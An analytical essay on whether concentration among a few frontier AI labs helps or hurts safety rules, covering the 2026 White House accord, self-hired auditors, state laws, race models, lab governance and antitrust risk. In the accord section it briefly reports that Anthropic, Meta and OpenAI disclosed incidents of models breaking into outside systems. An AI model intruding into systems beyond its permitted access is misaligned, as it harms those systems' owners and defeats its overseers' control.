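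After Anthropic delivered Claude to the Pentagon, it could neither see nor stop what the military did with the model, much like a developer that has published its weights. It could still withhold the next version. Developers of open-weight models can do the same, as Meta did when it kept Muse Spark closed. But withholding a new model puts pressure only on users who need the latest one. Someone who wants to write spam or make fake nude pictures can keep using the old model for years.

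## Whether concentration helps or hurts safety rules

Executives from six companies signed the main US AI safety agreement of 2026. Some people see this concentration as an advantage, because a government can bargain with six companies but could hardly bargain with hundreds. Others expect companies that negotiate their own rules to write ones that suit them.

### The case for a few large labs

The argument that concentration helps rests on three premises:

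1. A few firms can reach an agreement and keep it more easily than many can.
2. Inspectors can watch a few firms closely.
3. Firms with high profits can afford safety work that firms close to breaking even would skip.

The economic theory of repeated games supports the premise about agreements. Suppose some labs agree to a slower release schedule and share a profit of 60 a year. A lab that breaks the agreement takes the whole 60 for one year, after which everyone races and nobody earns anything. With two labs, each chooses between 30 every year and 60 once, so it keeps the agreement if a dollar earned next year is worth at least 50 cents to it now. With six labs, each chooses between 10 every year and 60 once, and that dollar has to be worth at least 83 cents. A lab that fears running out of cash, or thinks the race will soon be over, won't be that patient.

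The calculation assumes that everyone notices a breach at once, so agreement depends on inspection. The same calculation is the textbook explanation of price cartels, so whatever makes it easier for labs to agree on safety also makes it easier for them to agree on prices.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The accord gave no dates, but the companies added some in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

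| Layer | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

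The accord supports the premise that a few firms can agree. Six rivals signed the same two-page accord and accepted common deadlines about two months later. They also promised to keep their models from breaking into outside systems, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed recent incidents of that kind. But they agreed easily partly because the accord requires little. It creates no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese lab.

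The accord's provisions on inspection are weaker. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, and the accord sets no date for finishing the audit. Each company also hires its own auditor. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied auditors whom industrial plants chose and paid to measure their pollution. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, the reports became more accurate and the plants polluted less. An auditor of frontier models may feel even more pressure to please the companies, because it has only six likely clients. Concentration therefore makes inspection easier for a public inspector but harder for an auditor who depends on the companies for work.

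The accord is a weak test of whether large firms can afford more safety work, because setting up a team and hiring an auditor costs very little compared with a compute bill of billions of dollars a quarter.

### The plan for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other

Rivals have the staff and knowledge to test a frontier model properly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* later reported that the two labs had also nearly reached a formal agreement. According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, they dropped the plan at the contract stage, for reasons nobody has made public.

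Ehsan suggests three obstacles to voluntary testing between rival labs. The tester learns a rival's capabilities and weak points, which a company would normally protect as trade secrets. It also collects answers that it could use for distillation. And if a lab releases a model despite a rival's written warning and someone gets hurt, the warning is evidence that the lab knew of the risk. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, thinks the liability in that case "would be enormous". Labs that stay out avoid this legal risk, so Ehsan concludes that only a rule for everyone would work.

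These are guesses about motive on a website for investors, and Ehsan relied on another outlet's summary of the original report. The liability point still holds, but fear of a lawsuit would also make a lab take a rival's warning seriously. The episode counts against the premise that having few firms is enough to produce an agreement, because it involved only two, and they had already tested each other once.

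### The case against

The argument that concentration hurts also has three premises:

1. A dominant firm faces less pressure from customers to make its product safer.
2. Large firms have the money and access to shape the rules.
3. Costly requirements shut out small rivals, whether or not anyone intends it.

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 why a monopolist can choose the wrong level of quality. It sets quality to suit the customer on the verge of leaving, even though the other customers' preferences also matter to society. Suppose a lab sells one model to 100 customers. Half would pay $100 for it, or $110 if it were safer. The other half would pay $60 and don't care about safety. The lab earns most by charging everyone $60, for a total of $6,000. Making the model safer would cost $3 per customer, or $300 in all, and be worth $500 to the customers who care. But the lab can't raise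 its price without losing the other half, so it has no financial reason to make the change. A competitor could sell the safer model to the customers who want it.

Spence's reasoning assumes that customers can tell how safe a model is and that they bear the harm themselves. This fits a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice or leaks a company's files, but not a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon, because the victims aren't the lab's customers and no competitor gains by protecting them.

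The evidence on whether large companies shape the rules in their favor is mixed. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met at the White House over a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the government kept the rulebook private and that smaller labs were unhappy. ARI, a group that advocates AI regulation, and its allies asked Trump to publish it in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A small lab can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen, so the secrecy favors the companies that attended the meeting even if the rules are fair.

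Anthropic faces the most pointed accusations. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and promised "substantial financial backing" for it. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* claims that Amodei's fears conveniently crush the competition. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

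A company can benefit from a good rule and sincerely support it. A better test than whether the company benefits is whether the rule costs it a larger or smaller share of its revenue than it costs its rivals.

### Safety costs as a barrier to entry

Azoulay and colleagues counted safety and governance among the assets that could protect large developers. The best evidence that regulation can protect large firms comes from privacy law. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked the outside services, such as advertising and visitor statistics, that more than 110,000 websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. The websites cut back on these services, but Google lost less than other suppliers and gained share in important markets such as advertising and analytics. A website that is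 liable for its suppliers' mistakes has reason to keep the supplier that looks most able to comply.

The effect may not last. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that in the week after GDPR enforcement began, use of such suppliers fell by 15 percent and concentration rose by 17 percent. By the end of 2018 both changes had faded overall, though not in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The GDPR applied to companies of every size, so the finding is a warning about rules that don't exempt smaller companies.

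US states have tried to avoid this problem by putting the heaviest duties on large developers.

| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

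In California and New York, these duties apply only above a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. If a full compliance program costs $30 million a year, it would bankrupt a startup with revenue of $20 million, but it is about 0.04 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The threshold exempts the startup, which answers the objection that safety rules protect incumbents from newcomers. However, a developer whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million gains $20 million in sales and takes on $30 million in compliance costs. A fee that rose gradually with revenue would avoid this jump in costs.

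Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A lab with billions from investors and no product on sale yet can train a frontier model while its revenue stays below the threshold, and so can a lab that gives its models away. For the developers with the most revenue, the penalties are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

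Exempting small labs from safety rules can't stop customers from imposing similar requirements on them. If banks and hospitals come to expect the audits that large labs have, a small lab will need one to win their business. The GDPR also affected smaller suppliers through their customers, the websites that dropped them. Ehsan expects mandatory testing between labs to favor large companies because it would raise the fixed cost of releasing a model, and warns that two dominant labs certifying each other could keep others out without improving safety.

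### The race argument

A lab that slows down alone loses ground to the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this as a race in which each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first, so more safety always means less speed. That team avoids a catastrophe with probability *s*. Everyone gets 0 in a catastrophe. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

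Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and the prize is then worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safe value, Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is how much the teams mind losing, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* of 0.8, safety is 0.25 and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Either doubling the lead or halving *e* cuts that chance to 50 percent.

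More competitors usually mean a smaller lead. If the teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is one third with two teams and one seventh with six. When *e* is 1, the average chance of catastrophe rises from 67 to 86 percent. But the risk depends on the size of the lead, not the number of firms, so two closely matched labs take more risk than six with one far ahead. Concentration of the kind that existed in late 2026, with several close rivals at the top, therefore gives little protection.

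In the model, Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety to give up. An audit or test between labs that shows a rival's weaknesses may therefore speed up the race if competitors see the results, even though it is useful to a regulator.

The assumptions are strong: the first team to finish wins everything, a catastrophe hits everyone equally, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. Real labs have shared the market so far, and a careless one loses business. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) instead treat safety as a problem that companies can solve together under the right conditions. They think cooperation is more likely when firms trust each other, gain more from cooperating, lose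 less if another firm cheats, gain less by cheating, and suffer more if nobody cooperates. Policy can affect these conditions. For example, an inspector who exposes cheating quickly limits what an honest lab loses.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. *Time* reported that the new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to what the model predicts, because only a lab with a lead can slow down without falling behind.

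In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach divides Anthropic's founding argument into two parts. The first is that powerful AI would arrive anyway, so safety-minded labs had to stay at the frontier. The second is that their example would then pull rivals into a "race to the top". Dubach thinks the first part is holding up but the second conflicts with the company Anthropic has become.

The criticism is strong. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the lab, and a promise that lapses when rivals press ahead gives them no reason to match it. If every lab waits for the others to pause, none will. Anthropic can reply that if it had paused and nobody had followed, it would have lost the position from which it argues for regulation. Neither side can prove its case, because no frontier lab has paused long enough to show whether others would follow.

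Anthropic's filing for its public offering takes the same position. Mowshowitz reads it as accepting outside evaluators inside the company while making any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. He thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written for investors, so it is unlikely to contain promises to forgo revenue, but on his reading, future shareholders should not expect Anthropic to slow down alone.

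### Can owners restrain a lab?

Cloud companies own large stakes in the labs, but they mostly benefit from faster growth, since a slower lab would buy less computing power from them. Their formal powers over the labs are also limited. For example, court papers made public in 2025 showed that Google's stake in Anthropic gave it no votes or board seat. A cloud company does bear part of the loss if a lab's model causes a disaster, but it could limit that loss by selling shares.

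In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and the staff, and nearly all employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not keep the company running without its employees and Microsoft's computing power.

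OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, and a Foundation safety committee can stop a release. The Foundation also held about a quarter of the shares after the reorganization. A stake that size would be worth over $200 billion at the March 2026 valuation, so the Foundation would lose a lot of money by halting a model.

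Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders will therefore have little power to push Anthropic to go faster, but few people will be able to restrain the founders. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The founders lose control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, and only then would the trust run Anthropic.

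Both structures can protect a cautious leader from investors, but they do much less to restrain a leader who isn't cautious. They also don't bind other labs, so an owner who ordered a pause would face the same argument as any manager, that competitors would keep going.

### What antitrust law allows

In a September 12, 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that rival labs agree to coordinate on slower development. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Amodei thought the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

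On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. They seek triple damages and want to represent all paying subscribers. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Its weak point is that executives can publicly agree that slowing down would be wise without promising each other to do it.

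If the plaintiffs can show an agreement, good intentions may not help the labs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional rule against competitive bidding, which the engineers defended by arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court held that competitors can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, since that is a question for Congress. Labs that defended a pact to release models more slowly on safety grounds would be making a similar argument.

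Companies can also use cooperation on safety to avoid making their products safer. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay those controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. An agreement not to compete over cleaner cars would have removed the pressure on each company to build them.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of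 the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The government's resistance counts against the claim that the largest labs get whatever rules they want.

Labs can do a good deal of joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for it than the debate suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Under a US law on joint research and standard-setting, companies that register such a project also face ordinary instead of triple damages. Agreeing on release dates, limits to computing power or who may receive a model is legally much riskier than sharing a method for detecting dangerous behavior or a warning about a security flaw, because sharing leaves each lab free to release what it likes.

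The accord commits its signers to meet regularly on safety standards, and Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that oversees it. Officials who attend such meetings are unlikely to sue over them, but they can't stop private plaintiffs from suing. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued in their defense that federal officials had known of and gone along with their plan to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had not authorized the plan. A statute that set the same limits for every lab would remove this risk, since each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.
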